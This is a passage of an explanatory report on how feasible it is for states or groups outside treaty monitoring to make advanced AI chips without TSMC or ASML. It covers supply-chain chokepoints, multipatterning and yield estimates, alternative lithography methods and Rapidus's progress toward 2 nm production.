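# Making advanced AI chips without TSMC and ASML: how feasible it is for an actor outside monitoring

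## How AI chips are made and who controls the scarce steps

An AI chip is a processor designed to do the many calculations that AI models require, chiefly multiplying large matrices. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips but owns no factory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the advanced ones. The finest layers of the newest chips require a machine that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells.

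Several proposals for treaties on advanced AI rely on chip production being this concentrated. If nearly every AI chip passes through a few factories, inspectors there can count the chips and track them to data centres. This stops working if someone can make such chips elsewhere, without TSMC or ASML. How hard that would be depends mostly on manufacturing. Printing fine lines is only one part of that process, though it gets most of the attention.

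### From a drawing to a server

Making an advanced chip takes more than 1,000 steps, according to *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a Georgetown University policy brief. Many of those steps repeat a handful of operations, which a single chip is enough to illustrate. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, is a convenient example because analysts often measure stocks of AI hardware in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100.

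Engineers begin by describing in code what the chip should do. Design software, known as electronic design automation (EDA), turns that description into logic gates, places the transistors (about 80 billion on an H100), and routes the wires. It also checks the layout against the rules of the fab, the factory that will make the chip. Those rules are specific to one production process, so a company moving a design from TSMC to another manufacturer must redo much of the layout. Designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms.

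The layout then goes to a mask shop, which makes the photomasks. Each photomask is a plate that carries the pattern of one layer of the chip, and an advanced processor needs dozens.

The fab starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 mm across, and builds many copies of the chip on it at once, layer by layer. (Wafer starts per month are the usual measure of a fab's size.) For each layer, a machine coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto the resist, and a developer washes part of the resist away. Etching tools then use plasma to cut into the areas the resist no longer covers. Deposition tools lay down films of metal or insulator, sometimes one layer of atoms at a time. Inspection tools look for defects and measure how well each layer lines up with the one beneath it, because an error of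 a few nanometres can ruin the chip. The fab repeats this cycle on each wafer for months.

Immersion DUV lithography machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nm, which passes through a layer of water on its way to the wafer. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines use 13.5 nm light, so they print much finer lines in one exposure. Immersion machines can reach similar densities only by multipatterning, which means forming one layer in several steps. This tends to lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. EUV light is hard to produce and steer. A laser hits droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second to make a plasma that gives off the light. Because glass and air both absorb EUV light, the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses and works in a vacuum.

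Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing process a node and label it 28 nm, 7 nm, 5 nm and so on, though the label no longer measures any one feature. TSMC makes the H100 on a process in its 5 nm family.

An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit right beside the processor, because without it the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. The dies are DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and memory companies make them in their own fabs, some with EUV machines. They connect the dies vertically and set the stack on a base die that passes data to and from the processor. Samsung makes the base die of its HBM4, the newest generation, on its own 4 nm process, according to Park Ji-eun's iNews24 article *Samsung's second-quarter HBM share jumps from 21% to 33%* (2026). At least one company's memory stack therefore now includes an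 advanced logic chip, and an actor who can't make such chips may also have trouble making this kind of memory.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and its stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) closely enough that they work as one device. TSMC's method, CoWoS, places them side by side on a slice of silicon that contains fine wiring. Contract manufacturers then put the tested packages into servers; *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) gives Hon Hai and Wistron as examples. Server assembly is the easiest stage to replace. Packaging and memory are harder to replace, and without HBM, even a fab that makes flawless processors can't produce a chip that competes with current AI chips.

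### Who supplies the scarce steps

A chokepoint is a step with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls the product. The market researcher TrendForce published its latest figures on foundries, companies that make chips to other companies' designs, in *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) gives Counterpoint Research's figures for DRAM market shares, and Park gives Counterpoint's figures for HBM. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu (2026) collected figures for most other steps from published data.

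| Step | Suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia | 86% (Akimitsu) |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | 74% together (Akimitsu) |
| EUV machines | ASML | 100% (Akimitsu) |
| Foundry work, all nodes | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | 72.5%, 5.9%, 5.4%, Q2 2026 (TrendForce) |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | 50%, 33%, 18%, Q2 2026, rounded (Park) |
| All DRAM | Samsung, SK hynix, Micron, CXMT | 38%, 29%, 21%, 9%, Q3 2026 (The Korea Times) |
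| Advanced packaging for AI chips | TSMC | about 90% (Akimitsu) |

TSMC's 72.5% share understates its hold on AI chips because TrendForce counts all foundry work, including older processes used for products such as display driver chips. TSMC's share of the most advanced logic chips is around 90%, and only Samsung and Intel have manufacturing technology near that level. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expected TSMC to take 44% this year of a wider market that includes companies manufacturing their own designs. Zeng also reports that TSMC targets monthly capacity of 165,000 wafers at its 3 nm node and 125,000 for CoWoS, its advanced packaging technology.

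ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each, along with 45 immersion DUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML has a monopoly only on EUV, since Nikon of Japan also sells immersion machines. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 lists 5,100 suppliers, and some have no substitute. Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany is the only source of ASML's optics, and Trumpf, also German, builds the laser that strikes the tin, so anyone copying an EUV machine would also have to reproduce much of what Zeiss and Trumpf make. Cymer, a Californian company that ASML owns, makes the light sources, and competes with Gigaphoton of Japan on those for immersion machines.

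Advanced photoresist comes mainly from a few Japanese firms, including JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Fujifilm. In 2021, Khan listed resists and masks as chokepoints, along with lithography machines and design software. Several large companies make etching, deposition and inspection tools (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, and Tokyo Electron in Japan). None has a monopoly like ASML's, but there are few enough of them for export controls to cover.

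HBM is the least settled of the chokepoints. SK hynix's share of the HBM market fell from 64% to 50% in a year, while Samsung's rose from 15% to 33%. By June 2026, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron had all qualified to supply HBM4 to Nvidia, according to Nvidia's chief executive, quoted in Kim Hyun-il's Herald Business article *After Samsung, Micron too passes $1 billion in HBM4 revenue* (2026). But all three already made DRAM in enormous volume. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) comes closest to that among Chinese firms, and *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, puts it three to four years behind the leaders.

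Akimitsu ranks the steps by the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American antitrust agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. EUV lithography scores 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and HBM 4,174, though Counterpoint's newer market shares lower the HBM score to about 3,900. Akimitsu argues that a high score for these steps marks a real bottleneck because a step like EUV lithography has no substitute. Akimitsu also argues that the danger for a buyer is losing the input altogether, since a higher price for it would barely change the cost of the final product.

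That seems right for a company that has to sell its chips, but it's less clear for an actor outside a treaty. Market shares reflect who makes the best chips at the best price, and a government that wants computing power badly enough can accept worse chips at several times the price. Akimitsu's own findings on minerals support this doubt. Gallium is common in the ground, and nearly all of the world's supply comes from one country because that country built the refineries. Lithography is far harder than refining gallium, but people learned to do it too, and we can't infer from market shares how long others would need to learn it.

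### Three degrees of independence

Independent fabrication means making chips without new supplies or services from TSMC, ASML and the firms allied with them. There are degrees of independence, and people often disagree about whether China "can make its own chips" because they have different degrees in mind.

In the first degree of independence, a chipmaker keeps using ASML machines it already owns. The Chinese foundry SMIC comes close. According to American Affairs, it has faced pressure to make Huawei's most advanced designs by pushing its foreign equipment to the limit. The stock of such equipment is large. A third of the machines ASML sold in 2025, by number, went to China, and Tom's Hardware adds that some owners have reportedly upgraded older DUV machines through the grey market. Still, SMIC's output is not quite a test of this kind of independence, because China keeps buying machines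 and accounted for 23% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026. A fab that relied only on its existing machines would also have to find its own spare parts, service engineers and photoresist, and its output would presumably fall as the machines wore out.

In the second degree, the actor builds its own machines but uses foreign parts, which it buys openly, smuggles, or salvages from older equipment. The actor no longer needs ASML but still needs firms such as Zeiss, or someone willing to resell their products. Outsiders can find it hard to tell such a machine from a fully domestic one, since the difference is where the components came from. CEIAS mentions reports of Chinese EUV prototypes but judges that the prototypes are most likely far from reliable or fully functional.

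The third degree is making everything at home: the machines, optics, light sources, resists, masks, design software, memory and packaging. No country does this today. Khan thought it would be "incredibly difficult and costly" for any country, including the United States.

Under a treaty, what outsiders can still withhold from a chipmaker depends on how much it needs from abroad. If it relies on foreign machines it already has, inspectors could in principle list them from the seller's records, and their number stops growing when sales stop. If it builds its own machines with foreign parts, outsiders can still monitor the trade in those parts. If it can draw on a complete domestic industry, export controls no longer restrict it.

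### Four kinds of non-monitored actor

A non-monitored actor is a state, company or group whose chip production treaty inspectors do not see. There are four kinds, and they face different problems.

A large state that stays outside the treaty can build its fabs openly. It has money, engineers and usually an existing chip industry, and only the quality and number of its chips are in doubt. China would be the obvious example if it declined to sign.

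A party that cheats in secret has signed the agreement and accepts inspectors at its declared fabs while running an undeclared fab elsewhere. It may have the same resources as the large outsider, but it has to hide the building, the purchases and the staff. Every engineer it moves to the secret site will be missing from a site that inspectors visit.

A party that withdraws from an agreement can first accumulate fabs and expertise openly and lawfully. It can then use them for breakout, building up forbidden capacity before others can respond. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with explanatory notes, describes this case as especially concerning. Because chip factories can keep producing for many years, the draft allows sales of chips more readily than sales of chipmaking equipment.

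A small state, company or private group lacks nearly everything needed for the scarce steps. Such an actor matters mainly if a treaty's compute threshold, the amount of computing above which it forbids or monitors an activity, becomes low. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that as this threshold falls, a smaller, simpler fab could supply a violation, so more actors could consider building one.

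### The claim about the supply chain

The notes to one draft treaty describe the AI chip supply chain as "relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that AI chips need fewer than 20 fabs and concludes that these are comparatively easy to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that no covert fab could make frontier AI chips today because the necessary plant is too big and complex, and they expect this to stay true for some years.

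Some researchers question how long this concentration of chip manufacturing will last. The draft treaty paper concedes that China has its own emerging supply chain. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Yoon and colleagues (2026) warn that any system of control that relies on concentrated manufacturing has a window of opportunity that closes as the concentration erodes. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats the concentration as an asset that governments should preserve, partly through export controls on chipmaking equipment.

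The supplier figures are good evidence for the first half of the claim, that inspectors could watch the existing chain, but weak evidence for the second half, which concerns a chain that does not yet exist. The useful evidence there is engineering, cost and the record of those who have tried. The word "clandestinely" also limits the claim to private groups and treaty parties that cheat in secret. A large state that never joined the treaty, or has just left it, has no reason to hide its fabs, so the claim could be true and the treaty could still fail against such a state.

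## What engineering analysis says about making advanced chips without EUV machines

A fab without EUV machines needs extra steps to print patterns finer than its light can print directly, and it still has to end up with enough working chips. Engineers can use short formulas to estimate how fine a pattern the fab can print and how many of its chips will work. The printing formula comes from optics and is close to exact, but the formula for working chips is cruder and depends on a number that fabs rarely publish.

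### The finest pattern one exposure can print

For a row of equal lines and gaps, the finest pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure is:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA

Pitch is the distance from one line to the next, so the half-pitch is the width of a single line. The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The coefficient k1 covers everything else in the process, such as the resist and the angle at which light reaches the mask. ASML gives the physical limit of k1 as 0.25.

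That limit comes from diffraction. A mask full of fine parallel lines splits the light into several beams, and the finer the lines, the wider the beams spread. The lens has to collect at least two of them, because interference between the beams recreates the lines on the wafer. If the lines are too fine, only one beam gets through and the resist receives an even dose with no lines. Engineers can print the finest lines a lens allows by tilting the incoming light so that two beams pass through opposite edges of the lens, which gives a k1 of exactly 0.25. They also distort the shapes on the mask so that the printed shapes come out right, a technique that ASML's *Pushing k1 further* calls optical proximity correction.

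ASML's *Lenses & mirrors* gives an NA of 1.35 for the company's best DUV machines. Most EUV machines have an NA of 0.33. With realistic values of k1, the formula gives:

- Immersion DUV: 0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 = 40 nm
- EUV: 0.32 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 = 13 nm

The specifications of actual machines are close to these results. ASML's product page *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* lists a resolution of 38 nm for an immersion model, and Environmental Expert's *Model TWINSCAN NXE* lists 13 nm for an EUV model. EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter, but the lines are only about three times finer because the mirrors collect a much narrower cone of light. The newest EUV machines raise the NA to 0.55, and ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE* lists their resolution as 8 nm.

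Immersion machines are already close to their physical resolution limit. A resolution of 38 nm implies a k1 of 0.27, and at the limit the same machine would print 36 nm. Tuning the machine therefore cannot produce lines as fine as a 5 nm process requires.

A half-pitch of 40 nm means a pitch of 80 nm. The wires in a chip's lowest metal layers are usually its tightest pattern apart from the transistors, and in advanced processes their pitch is far below 80 nm. The pitches in this table are typical values and vary by several nanometres between companies.

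| Node | Tightest wire pitch | Immersion DUV must divide its pitch by | EUV exposures at 0.33 NA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 40 nm | 2 | 1 |
| 5 nm | 28–30 nm | 4 | 1 on paper, often 2 |
| 3 nm | 24 nm | 4 | 2 |
| 2 nm | 20 nm | 4, with nothing to spare | 2 |

The formula makes the figures in the EUV column too optimistic. It applies to plain parallel lines, but a real layer also has line ends and corners, which print rounded. Each EUV photon also carries about 14 times the energy of a DUV photon, so an equal dose contains about a fourteenth as many photons. The number reaching a single small hole therefore varies noticeably by chance, and some holes fail to open. For these reasons, chipmakers start to split layers between two EUV exposures at a pitch of around 30 nm. EUV delays the need for multipatterning by a couple of nodes, and TSMC and its rivals now use both together.

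### Dividing one layer among several exposures

The most direct kind of multipatterning is litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE). Software divides the pattern of one layer between two masks so that neighbouring lines never share a mask. The fab prints the lines from one mask and etches them into a hard mask, a tough film that holds the pattern on the wafer. It then replaces the resist, prints the lines from the other mask into the gaps and etches again. Two patterns with an 80 nm pitch combine into one with a 40 nm pitch. A fab can repeat the cycle a third or fourth time, and Samsung used four cycles for the tightest wires of its first 7 nm process.

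LELE is vulnerable to overlay error, the misalignment between one exposure and the next. The NXT:1980Fi holds overlay to 2.5 nm when a wafer moves between machines of the same type. At a 40 nm pitch, lines and gaps are each 20 nm wide, so a 2.5 nm error leaves a gap of 17.5 nm on one side of a line and 22.5 nm on the other, and the circuit may well still work. At a 28 nm pitch, the gaps are only 14 nm wide, and the same error narrows one by almost a fifth, which slows signals and makes short circuits more likely. Raaijmakers reports in *ASML reduces DUV overlay error to 1 nanometer* that the error on ASML's best immersion models fell from 3 nm in 2010 to 1 nm on the NXT:2050i. An actor who can get only older or mid-range machines therefore loses some of the overlay accuracy that multipatterning needs.

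Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids most of this problem by using a film to set the distance between lines:

1. The fab prints a set of temporary lines, called mandrels, at a pitch of 80 nm.
2. It deposits a thin film of even thickness over the whole surface, including the sides of the mandrels.
3. It etches straight down. This clears the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it standing against the sides of each mandrel.
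4. It removes the mandrels. Each one leaves behind two thin walls, called spacers, so there are now twice as many lines at a pitch of 40 nm.
5. It etches the pattern of the spacers into the layer below.

In self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP), the fab uses the spacers as new mandrels and repeats the deposition and etching, which reduces the pitch to 20 nm. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a Huawei phone processor made by SMIC and identified SAQP from the spacing of its fins, the ridges of silicon that form the transistors. The fins sit on a grid of about 32 nm, a quarter of a printed pitch of 128 nm.

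Deposition tools can control the thickness of a film almost to the atom, so spacers are much more regular than lines from two separate exposures. Errors in the mandrels still affect them. If a mandrel is slightly too wide, the gaps beside it alternate between wide and narrow, and the error carries over into a second round of spacers.

The larger drawback is that spacers form only parallel lines of fixed width, joined in loops around the ends of the mandrels. To turn these lines into wires, the fab has to cut them in the right places, and each set of cuts needs a mask and an exposure aligned with the existing pattern. In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, chentfred counts up to five masks for one such layer, one for the mandrels and four for cuts and blocks. Designers are also limited to wires that run in one direction and fit the widths the spacers allow. SMIC has applied for a patent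 on a way around these limits, in which SAQP forms the dense zones of a layer and LELE forms the looser ones, using the same five masks.

The next table compares the methods. The costs are rough industry estimates from EUV's early years. They cover only patterning and are shown as multiples of the cost of a single immersion exposure.

| Method | Finest pitch | Masks per layer | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
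| One immersion exposure | 80 nm | 1 | 1 |
| LELE | 40 nm | 2 | 2.5 |
| SADP | 40 nm | 1, plus cuts | 2 |
| SAQP | 20 nm | 1, plus up to 4 for cuts | 3 |
| One EUV exposure | 26 nm | 1 | 4 |

By these estimates, an EUV exposure cost more than quadruple patterning, but chipmakers adopted EUV anyway because it saved steps and gave designers more freedom. EUV machines have become much faster since then. According to van Gerven's *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools*, the NXE:3800E processes more than 220 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous model.

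### What the extra steps add up to

A small fab without EUV would need relatively few immersion machines. TSMC's 5 nm process uses EUV for up to 14 layers. If a fab starting 10,000 wafers a month replaced each of those layers with five immersion exposures, it would need 70 exposures per wafer, or 700,000 a month. ASML's NXT:1980Fi immersion machine can expose 330 wafers an hour, or about 214,000 a month if it runs 90% of the time, so a little over three machines would be enough at the rated speed. Real speeds are lower and the less demanding layers need machines too, but even a dozen would be few compared with the 45 immersion machines that ASML sold in a single quarter this year.

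Time is a bigger problem. Replacing 14 masks with 70 adds 56 trips through coating, exposure, etching, cleaning and inspection. If each trip takes one day, a plausible figure for a busy fab, every wafer spends eight weeks longer in production. This delay is tolerable once the process works, but it does much more harm during development, because engineers have to wait those extra weeks to find out whether a change to the early layers has helped.

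Multipatterning also requires more etching, deposition and inspection tools, because each pass uses them. The best of these tools come from the few American and Japanese companies that export controls already cover. The mask shop also needs more capacity, and its most precise writing machines come from IMS Nanofabrication in Austria and NuFlare in Japan. An actor who gives up EUV therefore relies more on all the other suppliers, unless it can replace them too.

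Estimates differ on how far a fab can take multipatterning. chentfred calculates that SAQP with an immersion machine can reach a pitch of 19 nm, tight enough for the wires of a 2 nm process. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* puts the practical reach of multipatterning at the 7 nm node. It treats 5 nm as possible, though SMIC doesn't seem to have a viable yield there. These estimates are compatible, since the calculation concerns what a fab can print and the forecast concerns what it can manufacture in quantity.

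Predictions that multipatterning was about to reach its limit have often been wrong, though. Around 2013, advocates of EUV argued that triple patterning left no workable margin for error at the 10 nm node. Samsung then used triple patterning at 10 nm, and TSMC made its first 7 nm chips without EUV. Intel reached a pitch of 36 nm with quadruple patterning, though years later than planned. In the Huawei processor, Ahmad and Wagner measured a wire pitch of 32.5 nm, between those of TSMC's 7 nm and 5 nm processes. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* accepts this as a real achievement but says that it adds complexity and cost, risks lower yields and limits design.

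So the formula doesn't show that a chipmaker needs EUV to make 5 nm chips. Any barrier to making them without EUV would have to come from yield.

### How yield depends on defects and chip size

The simplest model of yield assumes that fatal defects land on the wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre. A die (one chip's worth of silicon) with an area A then receives A × D of them on average, and the chance that it receives none is:

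yield = exp(−A × D)

A large AI processor might have an area of 650 mm², or 6.5 cm². With 0.1 defects per cm², the yield is exp(−0.65), or 52%. With 0.3 defects per cm², it's exp(−1.95), or 14%. A fab with the higher defect rate therefore needs 3.7 times as many wafers to make the same number of working chips.

Yield falls much less for a small chip. Ahmad and Wagner give the area of the Huawei phone processor as about 140 mm², for which the model gives yields of 87% and 66% at the same two defect densities. A company could therefore sell phones profitably using a process that would leave most of its AI processors defective, so a new phone chip is weak evidence that the same fab can make AI chips in quantity.

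TSMC's early results show how large this effect can be. In December 2019, the year before it began volume production at 5 nm, TSMC announced an average yield of about 80% on test chips with an area of 18 mm². Taken at face value, that yield implies 1.2 defects per cm² under the model. At that defect density, only about three in 10,000 dies of 650 mm² would work. Even with EUV machines, the best suppliers and decades of experience, TSMC still had to reduce its defect density greatly before customers could order large processors.

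A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 707 cm², so going from 0.1 to 0.3 defects per cm² adds about 141 fatal defects per wafer. Spread over the 56 additional masks in the example above, that is about 2.5 defects per mask. In the model, even this small number per mask is enough to reduce the yield of a large chip from 52% to 14%.

Real yields can be higher or lower than the model predicts. Defects tend to cluster, so several often fall on the same die, which leaves more of the others working. Designers also build in spare parts. The H100 has 144 processing blocks, and Nvidia sells it with 132 switched on, so a defect in one of the others does no harm. A company can also make two half-size dies and join them, though this requires the kind of advanced packaging that TSMC dominates. At 0.3 defects per cm², 38% of 325 mm² dies work, compared with 14% of full-size ones. Yields can be lower than predicted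 because the model leaves out faults that aren't random. A badly aligned exposure can spoil a whole wafer, and some chips pass every logic test but run too slowly or draw too much power to be useful. Multipatterning makes misalignment more likely, so a fab that relies on it may have a lower yield than its defect count suggests.

A yield of 14% would ruin a foundry that had to compete with TSMC, but a government less concerned with price could accept it if its fab could process enough wafers. If the yield were near zero, no realistic number of wafers would be enough. Engineering analysis can't predict which of these yields a newcomer would get.

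### Routes that avoid ASML's scanners

Multipatterning removes the need for EUV machines but still requires immersion machines, which come almost entirely from ASML. AI Futures Project cites a 98.7% market share for ASML in 2024, with the rest going to Nikon. An actor cut off from both companies would have to build its own immersion machine or pattern its wafers some other way.

Several companies and laboratories are working on alternatives to EUV machines. They usually announce the width of the finest line they have printed, which is the easiest result to demonstrate. A fab also has to align each layer with the one below, expose wafers quickly and keep defects rare, and there is much less evidence about how well the alternatives do these things.

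**Nanoimprint** replaces the lens with a stamp. The machine puts droplets of liquid resist on the wafer, presses a quartz template into them, hardens the resist with ultraviolet light and lifts the template off. Wavelength no longer limits the resolution, so the lines can be as fine as those on the template. But the template touches the wafer, so a trapped particle can spoil the pattern or damage the template, which repeats the flaw on every later print. The template is also harder to write than an optical mask because its pattern must be actual size, while the mask's is four times larger.

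Canon put a nanoimprint machine on sale in 2023 and delivered one to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a research consortium, in 2024. Canon says the machine prints lines 14 nm wide, which it equates with the 5 nm node. The Japanese company Kioxia has tested the technique for years for memory chips, which tolerate defects fairly well because they contain spare cells. No chipmaker is publicly known to use it for advanced processors in volume. Prinano, a Chinese company, said in 2025 that it had delivered its own machine to a customer and that the machine could print lines narrower than 10 nm. It named memory, small displays, optical chips and packaging as uses, and published little about alignment, which matters most for a processor with dozens of layers.

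Neither machine contains an ASML scanner, though a fab would probably still want one for the layers unsuited to imprinting. Canon's machine is of limited help to an actor outside a treaty, since Japan could refuse to export it. Prinano's would be more useful if it performs in a fab as the company claims.

**Electron-beam writing** needs no mask, because a beam of electrons draws the pattern directly in the resist. It can make lines less than 10 nm wide. Mask shops use it every day, and laboratories use it to make experimental chips. In 2025, Zhejiang University presented a Chinese electron-beam machine for research that writes lines 8 nm wide.

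Electron-beam lithography is slow. A sensitive resist needs a charge of roughly 30 microcoulombs per cm². If the pattern covers half of a 300 mm wafer, each layer needs about 0.011 coulombs, which a fine beam of 10 nanoamperes takes 12 days to deliver. Raising the current blurs the pattern, because electrons repel one another. To match an immersion machine at 330 wafers an hour, a fab would need almost 100,000 such beams. Mapper, a Dutch company, spent years on a machine with thousands of parallel beams and went bankrupt in 2018, after which ASML bought its intellectual property. Someone who wanted a handful of chips could write them this way without ASML's help, but the method is far too slow at present for thousands of AI processors. An independent fab would still need electron-beam machines to write its masks.

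**X-ray lithography** uses shorter wavelengths than EUV. IBM and others made working chips with it in the 1980s and 1990s by holding a full-size mask just above the wafer. The masks were fragile and hard to make, and ordinary optical machines kept improving, so the industry dropped it. Substrate, an American start-up, publicly revived the idea in October 2025. It generates X-rays with a particle accelerator and has shown pictures of printed features about 12 nm wide. The company says it can match the resolution of ASML's newest machines, and that it will run its own fabs and start volume production in 2028. Pictures of a few good patterns don't establish the machine's alignment accuracy, defect rate or speed, and AI Futures Project calls the effort speculative. If Substrate succeeds, it won't need ASML. A foreign government would still have to steal or reinvent the machine, but it would know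 that one can be built.

**Accelerator light sources** replace only the part of an EUV scanner that produces the light. A brighter source is useful because each EUV mirror reflects about 70% of the light that hits it, so only about 2% remains after eleven reflections. The American company xLight is developing a free-electron laser, in which an accelerator sends electrons through a row of alternating magnets to make them give off EUV light. xLight has said it hopes to expose its first wafers by 2028. According to AI Futures Project, it plans to pipe the light into ASML's scanners inside the fab. This approach therefore wouldn't help an actor without access to those scanners.

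Tsinghua University in Beijing has a different design, steady-state microbunching (SSMB). Electrons circulate in a ring while a laser gathers them into bunches shorter than the wavelength of the light they will emit. The electrons in each bunch then radiate in step, which makes the light far stronger. In 2021, Tsinghua and its German partners reported that electrons in a ring in Berlin kept this arrangement for one full turn. They used an infrared laser with a wavelength about 80 times longer than EUV, so the experiment confirmed the principle, but most of the engineering remained to be done. AI Futures Project says the Tsinghua group has reportedly received funding for a test site in Xiongan, near Beijing.

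A Chinese EUV machine with an SSMB source would not depend on ASML, but its builders would still need the mirrors and the rest of the machine, including stages that position the wafer to within about a nanometre. China's EUV prototype in Shenzhen reportedly already produces EUV light but is still far from making working chips.

In **directed self-assembly**, a coarse printed pattern guides certain polymers to arrange themselves into regular lines or dots when heated. In 2024, Fudan University in Shanghai demonstrated large arrays of defect-free holes made this way. The technique could reduce the number of masks needed for multipatterning, but the fab would still need a scanner to print the guides, and worries about defects have so far kept it out of production.

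**Two-dimensional materials**, films a few atoms thick made of substances such as molybdenum disulphide, would change what the transistor is made of rather than how it is printed. Because the film is so thin, the transistor's gate controls the current well and little of it leaks, so in principle the transistor can perform better than a silicon one of the same size. In 2025, researchers at Fudan reported a working 32-bit processor of this kind with 5,900 transistors, compared with about 80 billion in an H100.

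The Chinese start-up Yuanjiwei wants to turn the technology into a product. CNews' *Китай запускает производство чипов по норме 5 нм без EUV-машин* (2026) reports that it has a pilot line for 200 mm wafers and a first set of design rules for a 500 nm process, a generation that silicon chipmakers reached in the early 1990s. The company plans to reach 90 nm by the end of 2026, 28 nm in 2027 and the equivalent of 5 nm in 2029, all without EUV. It is allowing three years to get from 90 nm to 5 nm, which took silicon chipmakers well over a decade, and it is using a material that nobody has manufactured at scale. Even if its transistors work as well as it hopes, the company would still need immersion machines and multipatterning to print the wires connecting billions of them at a competitive density.

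## What new advanced fabs cost when every supplier will sell

The experience of chipmakers that set out to build advanced fabs when every supplier would sell to them is a better guide than the yield formula, which can't predict how many defects a newcomer's first wafers will have. These chipmakers could order ASML's machines, license a process, hire abroad and call in a supplier's engineers when a tool broke down. An excluded actor building the same kind of fab would have few of these advantages, so it should expect to take at least as long. Their costs are a less reliable guide, because an actor that doesn't have to sell its chips can build a smaller fab for an older node.

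### Rapidus, a foundry that started from nothing

Rapidus, a Japanese foundry, had neither a fab nor a process when it started in August 2022. No Japanese company was then making logic chips more advanced than about 40 nm, and Rapidus proposed to go straight to 2 nm. IBM had made a 2 nm test chip on a research line in Albany, New York, in 2021, and it partnered with Rapidus in December 2022 (Government of Japan, 2024). Rapidus licensed IBM's process and sent about 150 engineers to Albany to learn it.

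Construction began in September 2023 at Chitose, on the northern island of Hokkaido, and the first EUV machine arrived in December 2024. According to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus' First Chip Prototype* (2025), Rapidus began developing wafers with EUV equipment in April 2025 and printed its first 2 nm circuitry that July. Its chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, said the transistors worked but did not disclose how many of the chips did. Rapidus had no manufacturing history when it was founded, and it produced working transistors in just under three years.

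Rapidus seems to have had more trouble making circuits than transistors. Chipmakers usually test a new process on SRAM, the fast memory inside every processor. Each SRAM cell needs six transistors and the wiring between them. A processor can contain hundreds of millions of these cells in regular grids, which quickly expose defects and small differences between transistors. Rapidus was due to demonstrate working cells by summer 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (2026) cites unnamed people who told Bloomberg that the company had still not done so in November and was having trouble keeping dust out of the clean room. Rapidus has not confirmed a delay and stands by its plan to start volume production between October 2027 and March 2028. It is also unclear whether single cells fail or only large grids of them, which would be a smaller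 problem.

TSMC's progress at the same node suggests how much work Rapidus has left. In April 2023, TSMC's 2 nm SRAM test chip had a yield of over 50%. The yield was over 80% a year later and over 90% by May 2025, about half a year before volume production. TSMC therefore took about two and a half years to go from a 50% yield on the test chip to volume production. If Rapidus reached that yield at the end of 2026 and then moved at TSMC's speed, it would start volume production in mid-2029. DonanımHaber's *Japonya'nın 2 nm çip hedefi tehlikede* similarly reports that Bloomberg's sources think Rapidus may succeed, but several years late.

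AI chips are further off. In December 2026, ANSA's *Giappone, Rapidus rinvia la produzione di massa dei chip AI al 2028* (2026) cited a Nikkei report that Rapidus had postponed volume production of its high-performance chips until at least the year starting in April 2028. Its standard chips are still due on the earlier date. An executive blamed growing demands from customers, which have delayed the process design kit, the data that designers use to check whether the fab can make their chip. Even if Rapidus meets its new schedule, it will have existed for more than five and a half years before it makes AI chips in volume.

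Money has not been the obstacle for Rapidus so far. TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Launches Back-End Prototype Line* (2026) reports that the Japanese state had committed about ¥2.4 trillion by April 2026, and Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026) puts the support at $15 billion. The full plan combines state aid, guaranteed loans and private investment totalling about ¥5.8 trillion, or $36 billion at the same exchange rate, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Rapidus May Start Building 2nd Chip Plant in FY 2027* (2025). Rapidus intends to reach 25,000 wafers a month, as Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets mass 2nm chip production in 2027, quadruples capacity ramp up* reports. The plan therefore costs a little over $1.4 million per wafer of monthly capacity, though some of the money pays for research. Rapidus has a small staff of roughly 1,000,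 many of them veterans of Japan's older chip companies.

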